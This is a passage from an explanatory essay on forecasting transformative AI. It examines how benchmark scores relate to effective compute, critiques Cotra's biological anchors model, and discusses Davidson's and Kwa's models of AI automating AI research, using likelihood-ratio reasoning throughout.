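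The forecast failed because most of the smaller models scored close to zero, which left almost no trend to extend. Van Adrichem and colleagues gradually made the benchmark easier by showing the models part of a worked solution, showing them a solution with some words hidden, or letting a stronger model influence the choice of each token. Small models then scored above zero, and more help raised scores in much the same way as more compute did. They fitted a single curve to compute and help together, then set the help to zero to predict the score without it. Using only models with up to $10^{20}$ FLOP, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, they came within 3 points of the true result. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

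This method requires a series of smaller models built in the same way as the future system, so a developer could use it to forecast its own next model, but a timeline forecaster mostly can't. She has to extrapolate across developers and training recipes, where the same amount of compute doesn't produce the same ability.

Ruan and colleagues tried to solve that problem with 77 open models from 21 families. They found that a single factor explained nearly 80% of the variation in standard benchmark scores, and that three factors explained about 97%. Within each family, the main factor rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. To predict performance on harder tasks from these factors, they fitted curves to 47 models and tested them on 30 with more training compute. The factors gave much better predictions than raw compute did. They also published their curves and checked them four months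 later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up well.

They express a model's ability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it. This is effective compute with Llama 2 as the base, inferred from benchmark scores instead of from spending and algorithms. Ability measured this way predicts new scores fairly closely, but a future model's ability is uncertain because nobody can measure it until the model exists.

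Pimpale and colleagues tested the whole path from input to score. They started either from training compute or from release date, and went to the score directly or through a measure of general ability. One such measure was the main factor from Ruan and colleagues' approach. The other was Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. With 38 models, they repeatedly fitted the curves to earlier releases and predicted the best scores among later ones. The typical errors, in percentage points (root mean square), were:

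| Path to the score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the main factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Near a score of 50%, an error of 12 points is about 0.5 in log-odds and an error of 20 points is about 0.8. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so a forecast for a year ahead would probably do worse. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) predicts models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from their scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The 95% interval is about 16 points either way, even though these models already exist and have taken a related test.

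The most accurate path in the table starts from the release date, presumably because the date reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But it can't serve as the link function of a timeline model. A curve from date to score predicts the same score for September 2027 in every run, however fast effective compute grows, so the likelihood ratio would always be 1. The forecaster therefore has to use the compute-based paths, despite their larger errors.

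Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, checked whether the curve moves over time. For each amount of compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) would exceed. They fitted this curve to one period's models and compared it with models from the next period. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models above the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%. The comparison covered only amounts of compute that both periods had in common, so it shows that the curve was stable in that range but doesn't test whether it extends to larger systems.

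Mathematics was the main exception. Zhang and colleagues estimate that between 2022 and 2026, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Lvl 5, a set of competition problems. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Better training methods seem to have helped much more with mathematics than with knowledge. A link function that uses one figure for algorithmic efficiency will therefore tend to underpredict mathematics scores or overpredict knowledge scores.

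### Many benchmarks on one scale

An index built from many benchmarks avoids some of these problems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale by fitting

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\beta_b(A_m-D_b)\big)$$

to 1,324 scores. Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $A_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\beta_b$ determines how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The fit uses neither dates nor training compute. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version with new data as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

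Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To relate this to compute, they looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe. On average, each additional OOM of training compute added 0.39 units. A rise of 0.55 units a year would then correspond to about 1.4 OOMs of effective compute a year.

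But the estimates differed across the three generations, from 0.28 units per OOM for Llama 3.1 to 0.46 for Llama 2. The same rise in the index could therefore mean 2.0 or 1.2 OOMs a year, and a threshold 6 OOMs away could be three or five years off. Their estimate of progress in algorithmic efficiency is just as uncertain, with a central value of sixfold a year and a range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

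They also simulated data to see whether such an index could detect a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. It usually detected the doubling within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations without any acceleration. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, an alarm would be only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, times as likely when progress had accelerated as when it had not. The false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the amount of noise and data, so the highest possible likelihood ratio ranges from about 7 down to about 2.

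The index has a decent forecasting record so far. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underpredicted scores over the following year, because reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) came out soon after. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, with data to December 2025, gives a later trend of about 15 ECI points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so that trend implied a score of about 166 for September 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 167 for OpenAI's new model.

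### What breaks the link

Individual benchmarks can change far more abruptly than the index. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest section, went from a best score of about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In log-odds, this is a rise from −2.9 to 3.7 in 14 months. If the rise was steady, the score took just under six months to go from 20% to 80%. Since the ECI stayed close to its earlier trend over the same period, the leap doesn't require a general acceleration. A steep curve and ordinary growth could have produced it. (METR's finding of faster growth since October 2025 concerned Anthropic's models alone.)

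Before and after that window, Tier 4 could hardly distinguish between frontier systems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the spread of scores among models of the same period approaches zero. Each of Tier 4's 43 problems is worth 2.3 points, so a system that solves 42 scores almost the same as one that solves all 43, even if the better system could have solved much harder problems. For benchmarks in general, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that a benchmark's age and number of questions had the most consistent relationship with saturation.

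Forecasting is also difficult before the window. Ho and colleagues warned in December 2025 that their scale probably overstated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the available scores were on the flat bottom of the curve. A forecaster who fitted a curve to Tier 4 when scores were at 5% would have had to guess the slope.

Flawed questions change the shape of the curve. The two Tier 4 scores come from different sets of problems, 50 in the launch version and 43 in the corrected version that Epoch AI describes in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The correction addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so some of the rise may come from repairs to the test. Errors that remain can set a ceiling below 100%. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the best-fitting curves level off at 94% for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and at 92% for GPQA Diamond.

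In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best systems would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, using a curve that rises to 100%. That ceiling is too high if some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had such tests, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. A system that failed only those problems, about 82 of the benchmark's 500, would score about 84%. A score below 87% could therefore reflect bad tests, but it would count as evidence of slow growth in a timeline model that didn't account for them.

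Contamination, the leak of test questions into training data, inflates scores. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by predicting models' scores from their scores on another mathematics benchmark. They then checked whether models released after the questions became public did better than predicted. Those models did slightly better, but with 90 models the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.15), so modest contamination remains possible but unconfirmed.

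Training compute also leaves out the computation a system uses while answering. Reasoning models can score higher by using more of this computation, with no change in training. Pimpale and colleagues did not include it in their curves and warned that their forecasts might therefore be too low.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and sets how many attempts it gets. With the simple harness that Pimpale and colleagues built, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public harness using that model reached 62.2%. The difference is 1.2 in log-odds, which is equivalent to 0.8 OOMs of effective compute at the worked example's slope of 1.5. A forecaster who compares last year's score from a simple harness with this year's from a good one could mistake the effect of the better harness for nearly a year of fast growth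 in effective compute.

Replacing a benchmark with a harder version causes a similar problem, although using log-odds helps somewhat. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared six systems on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. A difference of one percentage point on MMLU corresponded to 1.31 points on MMLU-Pro, while a difference of one unit in log-odds corresponded to 0.98 units. Log-odds differences were therefore nearly the same on both tests, but six systems are too few to establish that this would continue.

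For the newest systems, forecasters often lack the compute figure as well. Costa examined 62 AI systems and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed system in his sample from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had an estimate. Forecasters can therefore fit the link function to open-weight systems and older closed ones, but most of the scores that make news in 2026 come from systems whose training compute they have to guess. If the guess is wrong by a factor of three, the predicted log-odds in the worked example shift by 0.7, nearly as much as the allowance for noise.

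## What the biological anchors model predicts before transformative AI arrives

The biological anchors model estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI) by scaling up the methods of 2020. Cotra wrote it for Open Philanthropy, which had asked her for a report on when human-level AI would arrive (Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors*). The model has two halves. The first is the threshold, a probability distribution over the compute needed to train TAI with 2020 algorithms. The second is a forecast of growth in effective compute, and almost everything anyone can observe before TAI arrives concerns this forecast.

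### How Cotra set the threshold

Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into producing it. The lifetime anchor is the amount of computation one brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is the amount all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, assuming that about $10^{21}$ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm.

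The other anchors start from the brain's speed. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculates their training compute as

$$\text{training FLOP}=F\times H\times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the computation a model uses per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra's central estimate is $10^{16}$ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. $P$ is the number of parameters, and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of data points needed to train them. $H$ is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of data needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This might be about one second for a model that predicts the next word, but it could be months or years for one that learns to run long projects.

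With 22 trillion data points and a horizon $H$ of 32 subjective seconds, training takes $10^{16}\times32\times2.2\times10^{13}$, or about $7\times10^{30}$ FLOP. This total is proportional to $H$. Cotra calls $H$ her biggest source of uncertainty and considers anything from one second to several years plausible, so she uses three neural network anchors, with short, medium and long horizons. A genome anchor assumes the brain's computing speed but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

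She gave each anchor a weight and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low.

### From the threshold to a date

As Epoch AI summarises them, Cotra's input trends are:

- the price of computation halves every 2.5 years or so, levelling off after a fall of 6 OOMs;
- spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP;
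- better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a cap that differs between anchors.

Together, these factors multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. The model then gives a probability of about 8% that transformative AI will be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050.

The next table uses Epoch AI's medians and weights. The dates are simplified by treating each anchor as a single threshold at its median, starting from the $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and ignoring the caps. The 10.7-fold rate is an estimate of actual growth since 2020.

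| Anchor | Median threshold (FLOP) | Weight | Reached at 2.5-fold a year | Reached at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 5% | 2031 | 2024 |
| Short horizon | $10^{32}$ | 15% | 2041 | 2028 |
| Genome | $10^{33}$ | 10% | 2044 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | $3\times10^{34}$ | 30% | 2048 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | $10^{37}$ | 20% | 2054 | 2033 |
| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% | 2064 | 2037 |
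| None of these | higher | 10% | – | – |

At the slower rate the medium-horizon date is 2048, so the simplification comes close to Cotra's own median.

### What faster growth implies for the arrival date

Readers can compare the input trends with new data each year, but in the published model that comparison has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Each trend has the same value in every Monte Carlo run, so growth can't differ between runs where transformative AI arrives early and runs where it arrives late. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that these fixed values made the model overconfident. Because of them, a reader who sees faster growth also has to change the model rather than update within it.

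Suppose instead that in 2020 she had thought the two growth rates in the table equally likely, whatever the threshold. Let "short" mean that TAI arrives before 2035, and count the "none of these" row as long. With slow growth, only the lifetime anchor, which has 5% of the weight, gives a short timeline. With fast growth, every anchor except evolution does, and together these have 80% of the weight. The probability of fast growth is therefore 0.80/0.85, or 0.94, given a short timeline and 0.20/1.15, or 0.17, given a long one.

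The likelihood ratio for learning that growth is fast is about 5.4. It takes her probability of TAI before 2035 from 42.5% to 80%.

This is strong evidence, but only because the example assumes the growth rate seen since 2020 will last. Spending on training cannot keep growing 2.5-fold a year for long. If annual growth fell back to 2.5-fold in 2030, effective compute would still reach the medium-horizon threshold by 2032, but it would not reach the long-horizon threshold before 2035. The likelihood ratio would then drop to 3.1, and the probability of a short timeline after the update would be 60%.

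### How the inputs fared

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander compared the model's inputs with what happened. He relied on John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's later model, which was built partly on Cotra's. Physical training compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, so effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year. Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow 3.6-fold. On those numbers, actual growth exceeded the forecast by 0.47 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.4 over five years.

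The figure of 3.6 is suspicious because it matches the actual growth in physical compute. Crox compared growth of roughly 12-fold with about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original settings, and 2.5-fold is also the product of Cotra's trends. Those growth rates would put the gap at about 3.4 OOMs over five years.

Cotra's trends begin in 2025. Before then she expected a rapid rise in spending, with the largest training run costing \$1 billion by 2025 and a dollar buying $4\times10^{17}$ FLOP. That implies $4\times10^{26}$ FLOP of physical compute, a little over twice the $1.8\times10^{26}$ that actual growth of 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3 gives. Her forecast of algorithmic progress was far too low. She expected algorithms to become about 4 times as efficient in five years, but the estimated gain is about 240-fold. As a result, effective compute in 2025 was about 1.4 orders of magnitude above her forecast.

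The gap is 1.4, 2.4 or 3.4 orders of magnitude, depending on what counts as the forecast. At recent growth rates, the difference between the lowest and highest figures equals about two years of progress. All three gaps are in the same direction, and algorithms are the main cause of each.

Alexander traces that error to how Cotra estimated algorithmic progress, on which she wrote that she had spent less time than on any other main component of the model. She relied mostly on Hernandez and Brown (2020), who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that nobody has trained. Assuming slower progress accounts for only about 0.5 of the 1.8 OOMs by which she underestimated algorithmic progress. Even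 the unadjusted 16 months would have been much too long, because a 3-fold yearly gain halves the compute needed in under 8 months. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one.

The 3-fold figure is uncertain, as the wide range of Ho and colleagues' estimate suggests. Algorithmic efficiency, the input that Cotra got most wrong, is also the hardest to score because outsiders have to infer it from how well models perform, whereas they can check spending and chip prices against records.

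Superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) predicted spending on AI training less accurately than Cotra did. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her values with their forecasts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was \$35 million, and the highest figure taken from the tournament was \$70 million. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost perhaps \$400 million to train. The superforecasters' longer-term forecasts imply that spending doubles every 8.4 years and compute prices halve every 4.1 years, so physical compute grows only 1.3-fold a year until 2050, compared with 1.9-fold under Cotra's trends. Using the tournament's numbers in the model in 2022 would have moved its TAI forecast later, but the data since then point to an earlier date.

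### The evidence from TAI not having arrived

Each year without TAI is evidence against the thresholds that effective compute has already passed. If 10% of the threshold distribution lay below today's effective compute, that 10% is removed and the remaining probabilities are divided by 0.9. A remaining range of thresholds that had a probability of 15% would then have 16.7%.

Under Cotra's distribution, reaching 2030 without TAI would lower the probability of TAI by 2050 only from 47% to 42%. Of the original 47 percentage points, 8 fall before 2030, so the probability of reaching 2030 without TAI is 39/47, or 0.83, if TAI arrives by 2050, and 1 if it arrives later. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.83.

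With faster growth, effective compute passes more thresholds sooner, so the absence of TAI by a given date rules out more of the distribution. At 10.7-fold growth a year, effective compute reaches about $4.5\times10^{29}$ FLOP in 2026, well above the lifetime anchor's median but about 200 times below the short-horizon anchor's. If each anchor is treated as a single point, the absence of TAI removes only 5% of the weight and raises the medium-horizon anchor from 30% to 31.6%. The reader whose probability of TAI before 2035 had risen to 80% would lower it to 79%.

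Even this small update may be slightly too large. The model estimates when a training run becomes affordable, but a developer still has to decide to do the run, build the data centre and finish training, so a threshold that effective compute passed only last year has hardly been tested.

Cotra had also used some of this evidence in setting her estimates, so a reader who treats the absence of TAI before 2020 as new evidence would count it twice. A direct calculation for the lifetime anchor gives about $10^{27}$ FLOP. She raised the median to $10^{28}$ partly because, as Epoch AI explains, the lower figure would have given a substantial chance that AlphaStar, a 2019 system that played the video game StarCraft, used enough compute to be transformative.

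### Why the model barely predicts intermediate capabilities

Cotra's model has no link function of its own, and she later wrote that she had been unsure what it implied for near-term progress. An AI system in 2020 could be compared with a small animal by computing power, but it was unclear how well a mouse would write code after thousands of years of selective breeding for coding.

Cotra thought that models trained on short horizons could probably automate more than 5% of economically valuable labour, or make it much more efficient. Her examples include customer service calls, scheduling, copy-editing and routine programming. But she expected this whether or not TAI itself needs long-horizon training. A good coding assistant is about equally likely whether the threshold for TAI is $10^{32}$ or $10^{37}$ FLOP, so its arrival has a likelihood ratio near 1 between the two thresholds.

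Even with a link function attached, high scores would be evidence about growth and not about the anchors.

Alexander tries to test the anchors against capabilities. AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, so he concludes that the shortest-horizon anchor "is ruled out". He also doubts that AI needs a horizon of years, because most human projects are shorter than that or can be split up.

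The first of these conclusions doesn't follow from Cotra's model. Her effective horizon describes how much data it takes to evaluate a change during training, while Alexander is talking about tasks that a finished system completes. A system could learn from short-horizon feedback and still do long tasks. If today's systems learned their hour-long skills mostly by predicting the next token, that would be some evidence for a short training horizon and a low threshold. Developers now also train them on longer tasks, so it's hard to say how much. Effective compute is still more than 2 OOMs short of that anchor's median, so the absence of TAI can't have ruled it out.

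Research on training can bear on the threshold more directly, although even the direction of the update may be unclear. Cotra had assumed that the data needed grows as the 0.8 power of the number of parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that, for the most efficient use of compute, data should grow in proportion to parameters. Cotra took this as a reason to expect a higher threshold, because her method sets the number of parameters by comparison with the brain, so more data per parameter means more compute. Some readers objected that a more efficient training method can only reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Both are right, because Cotra holds the model's size fixed, which raises the threshold, while these readers hold its performance fixed, which lowers it.

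### Cotra's own update

In 2022 Cotra moved her median for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040. Her probability of TAI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and she worked out the likelihood ratio that this implied:

$$\frac{0.35/0.65}{0.15/0.85}\approx3.05$$

Cotra's probability of TAI by 2050 rose only from 50% to 60%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 1.5. As in the six-case model, the ratio for the same evidence changes with the dividing date.

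Cotra got these ratios by working backwards from her old and new beliefs, and not all of the change between them came from evidence. The most important reason she gave was a lower bar for TAI. In 2020 she had imagined a system that could do nearly all remote work, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of machine learning research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon automate the rest. This is partly a change of milestone, so someone who keeps the 2020 milestone can't apply the full factor of 3. The lower bar also made short training horizons seem more plausible to her, but she changed her mind about the threshold through reasoning rather than because of a new result.

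The observations themselves played a smaller part. Her model had already given an 80% chance that scaling would eventually work, so deep learning's continued improvement with scale could add only a little. Progress on some benchmarks had been much faster than forecasters expected, and she counted this in favour of shorter timelines but was unsure how much weight to give it. She also found that she had underestimated the computation available per dollar in 2020 by a factor of nearly 10. Correcting that alone would bring every threshold about two and a half years closer at her original growth rate.

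### Do accurate inputs support the anchors?

Critics and defenders of Cotra's report have argued about whether its anchors are informative. Eliezer Yudkowsky called biological comparisons a trick that never works. He thought the computation used by a brain or by evolution had no useful connection to what an AI developer would need, and he expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the report mostly restated an assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running fall in the cost of computation, would continue. He also criticized the thin basis for the report's forecast of algorithmic progress, which turned out to contain the largest error.

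Alexander defends Cotra's forecast by arguing that AI progress has been smooth and measurable in effective compute, as she assumed, and that correcting one or two growth rates would have made the forecast look prescient in 2026. He cites Crox, whose update of Davidson's model puts AGI in about 2030.

New growth data alone moved Crox's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To reach late 2028, he also had to lower the threshold by nearly 4 orders of magnitude, based on his own estimate that AI in 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. His more cautious later scenarios average 2030. So about half of the shift came from replacing the threshold, which the anchors are meant to supply.

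Growth data can't confirm the anchors, because Cotra's growth trends are almost entirely separate from them, apart from the caps on algorithmic progress. So fast growth is just as likely if the lifetime anchor is right as if the evolution anchor is, and observing it doesn't change their relative weights.

Alexander also points out that the extreme anchors roughly cancel, so a reader could keep only the most plausible anchor and get almost the same forecast. The weighted average of the six thresholds is about $10^{34.8}$ FLOP, close to the medium-horizon anchor's $10^{34.5}$. One reply to his essay argued that if a method produces absurd estimates at both ends, readers should distrust its estimates in the middle too. Guesswork of this kind works when each guess is off by only about a factor of two, and nobody has shown that Cotra's guesses are close to that accurate.

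The outlying anchors barely affect the median because their effects cancel, but they do affect how much a reader can learn from growth, even if the middle anchor is sound. With the medium-horizon anchor alone, fast growth would mean TAI in 2031 and slow growth would mean 2048, so a reliable measurement of growth would settle whether TAI comes before 2035. With all the anchors and the reserve for higher thresholds, the likelihood ratio is only 5.4.

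According to the same reply, Yudkowsky's new approach had arrived in systems that use much more computation while answering. GPT-5 probably used less than 10 times GPT-4's training compute, while each earlier generation had used about 100 times its predecessor's. Alexander considers this change in the trend too small to matter over a dozen orders of magnitude. Others have defended Cotra by arguing that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person, so developers can't use them in place of many further orders of magnitude of training compute. If the reply is right, effective *training* compute is becoming a worse measure of progress, and Cotra's model would miss some of the gains even with perfect inputs.

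It is too early to conclude, as the reply also did, that Yudkowsky was right and Cotra wrong. TAI has not arrived, so nobody's date has been tested, and the changes so far have mostly been in other people's forecasts. The growth data do make 2050 look late, but that conclusion comes from using Cotra's kind of model.

Holden Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms but values the model for the more modest purpose of setting limits on the date of TAI (Cold Takes, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*). Training one huge model with 2020 methods is a brute-force route to TAI, and developers will probably find something cheaper, so the date at which brute force becomes affordable is a soft upper limit. This is a sensible way to read the model, but it leaves even less to check in advance. TAI in 2030 and TAI in 2045 would both be consistent with such a limit,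 and only a long wait without TAI would count against it. Even the evolution anchor might be too low to serve as a limit, because it counts the computation done by neurons but leaves out the environment in which animals evolved, and simulating that could add many OOMs.

David Schneider-Joseph raised a more specific problem in a comment repeated in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated how much less efficient AI is than the brain by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, yet by Cotra's own trend, 20 years of algorithmic progress should reduce the compute needed by about 2.4 OOMs. The estimate therefore can't measure how much the algorithms of 2020 still had to improve.

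Tasks that AI has already mastered could provide a fairer test of the anchors. A forecaster could use Cotra's method to estimate the compute needed to match human vision, based on the part of the brain that handles sight, and compare the estimate with the compute that successful image models used. One critic expects the method to overestimate, though he hadn't done the calculation when he said so. An overestimate would suggest that the method's threshold for TAI is also too high.

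## Compute models in which AI speeds up AI research

In the biological anchors model, AI contributes nothing to research before transformative AI arrives, so a forecaster can check little beforehand except the growth of the inputs. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model starts from the same distribution of thresholds but lets AI take over tasks gradually. Automating some research tasks raises research output, which raises effective compute, which lets AI automate more tasks. For the period before the final milestone, models with this feedback predict what share of AI research AI can do, how much faster researchers work with it, and how much developers spend on research.

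### The gap between 20% and 100% automation

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures progress by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year. His final milestone is AGI, meaning AI that can do all of these tasks. His central guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, training takes $10^{36}$ FLOP for AGI and $10^{32}$ FLOP for AI that can do 20% of the tasks.

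The effective-compute gap between the two is therefore 4 OOMs, though Davidson considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The evidence for this estimate is thin. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make it 5 OOMs. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest about 2 OOMs. If the hardest tasks require training on month-long projects, the gap is more than 5 OOMs.

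Suppose AI automates a share $x$ of research tasks. People move to the remaining tasks, so each of those gets $1/(1-x)$ times as much labour. AI can also do far more of the automated tasks than people did, which raises output further until the remaining human tasks limit it. With Davidson's best guess about that bottleneck, research output rises by a factor between $1/(1-x)$ and $1/(1-x)^3$, which is 1.25 to 2 at 20% automation, 2 to 8 at 50%, and 4 to 64 at 75%.

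In his central scenario, the feedback shortens the time from 20% to 100% automation from about 12 years to 5. Across his Monte Carlo runs, the median is 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

Most of the acceleration comes late. At 20% automation, research output has at most doubled, whether AGI is 2 years away or 12, so a forecaster who sees no speed-up at that stage learns very little about when AGI will arrive.

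### How the automated share bears on the threshold

Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, compared with 2053 for biological anchors with the same thresholds. His model has AI speeding up research, allows more spending on the largest training run, and can reach full automation sooner by running AI on enormous amounts of compute. (The model's website, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives a median of 2045. The 2040 that John Crox started from in his 2025 update is the date at the interactive version's original settings.)

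Crox's date of late 2028 for full automation depended on a lower threshold, which he inferred from an observation. He could not have done this with the biological anchors model. In Davidson's central estimates, 1% and 100% automation are 6 OOMs apart. If the threshold for full automation were $10^{36}$ FLOP, AI wouldn't automate even 1% of research tasks until about $10^{30}$. Crox judged that the best systems of 2024, at around $10^{27}$ effective FLOP, could already automate about 2.5%, so he kept the shape of Davidson's curve and lowered the threshold to $2\times10^{32}$.

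So the automated share can distinguish between thresholds only if the width of the gap is known. A gap of 9 OOMs would allow 1% automation at $10^{27}$ FLOP even with a threshold of $10^{36}$. Early automation can mean a low threshold or a wide gap, and only a low threshold means that AGI is near. Crox's alternative scenarios give some idea of how much this matters. With 10% automation in 2024, a gap of 4.5 OOMs and no slowdown in growth, full automation came in 2026. With 1%, a gap of 8 OOMs and a serious slowdown, it came in about 2035.

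### Investment in GATE

Davidson specifies how fast investment grows once people notice AI's economic potential. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) instead calculates investment as the amount a hypothetical planner would choose to maximise the long-run value of consumption. In the model, investment buys effective compute, effective compute automates labour, and automated labour produces economic output, some of which goes back into AI.

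Spending may therefore be evidence about the threshold as well as an input. In the basic version of the model, the planner knows in advance how much compute is needed for automation. Heavy spending would then be strong evidence of a low threshold, because the planner has much less reason to buy chips early if they won't pay off for decades.

Real investors don't have that knowledge. An optional version of *GATE* gives its investors uncertain beliefs about how compute translates into automation, which they revise as they see results. According to *GATE*, this uncertainty should make investment more moderate. Heavy spending by uncertain investors is evidence of what they believe, and it is evidence about the arrival date only to the extent that their beliefs are accurate. A forecaster who used the basic version to interpret a data-centre boom would get a likelihood ratio that is much too large.

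### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published a much smaller model in February 2026, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its milestone is 99% automation of AI research and development. The first equation gives the growth of algorithmic efficiency $S$:

$$S'(t)=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}S^{1-\beta}$$

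$L$ is human labour, $C$ is compute, and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. $L$ is divided by $1-f$ because people work only on the remaining tasks. Kwa assumes that plentiful AI labour on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of human labour on the others, which is the low end of Davidson's range. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ determine how much difference extra labour and compute make, and $\beta$ determines how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

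The second equation gives the automated share:

$$f(t)=\sigma\big(v\,[\ln(C(t)S(t))-\ln E_{hac}]\big)$$

Here $C\times S$ is effective compute, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $E_{hac}$ is the effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks. The parameter $v$ sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. Going from 50% to 73% automation takes $e^{1/v}$ times as much effective compute, which is 4.5 times if $1/v$ is 1.5 and 67 times if it is 4.2.

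Kwa describes his inputs as educated guesses:

| Quantity | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of $S$ in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| $1/v$ | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| $f$ in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Labour's share, $\alpha/(\alpha+\zeta)$ | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| $\alpha+\zeta$ | 0.8 to 1 |
| $\beta$ | 0.3 to 1 |
| Growth of $L$ | doubles each year until 2029, then 10% a year |
| Growth of $C$ | 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then slowing from 2-fold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058 |

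The median date for 99% automation is in 2032 and is most sensitive to the parameters $\beta$ and $1/v$. Slow automation alone pushes the median into 2036 only if $1/v$ is above about 3.6, and Kwa thinks a date after 2036 would also require a high $\beta$. Observations that depend on $v$, such as the automated share, are therefore the most useful to a forecaster.

### Why one reading isn't enough

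The model is simple enough to work through by hand if the feedback is left out, so that effective compute just grows 13-fold a year (2.6 × 5). The log-odds of $f$ then rise by $v\ln 13$ each year, which is 1.71 with fast automation ($1/v=1.5$) and 0.61 with slow automation ($1/v=4.2$). A run in the middle of both ranges reaches 99% in late 2031, about a year before the full model's median, so the shortcut is tolerable. Combining the two speeds with the two ends of Kwa's range for $f$ in January 2026 gives four runs:

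| Automated in January 2026 | $1/v$ | January 2027 | January 2028 | Years to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.5 | 65% | 91% | 3.3 |
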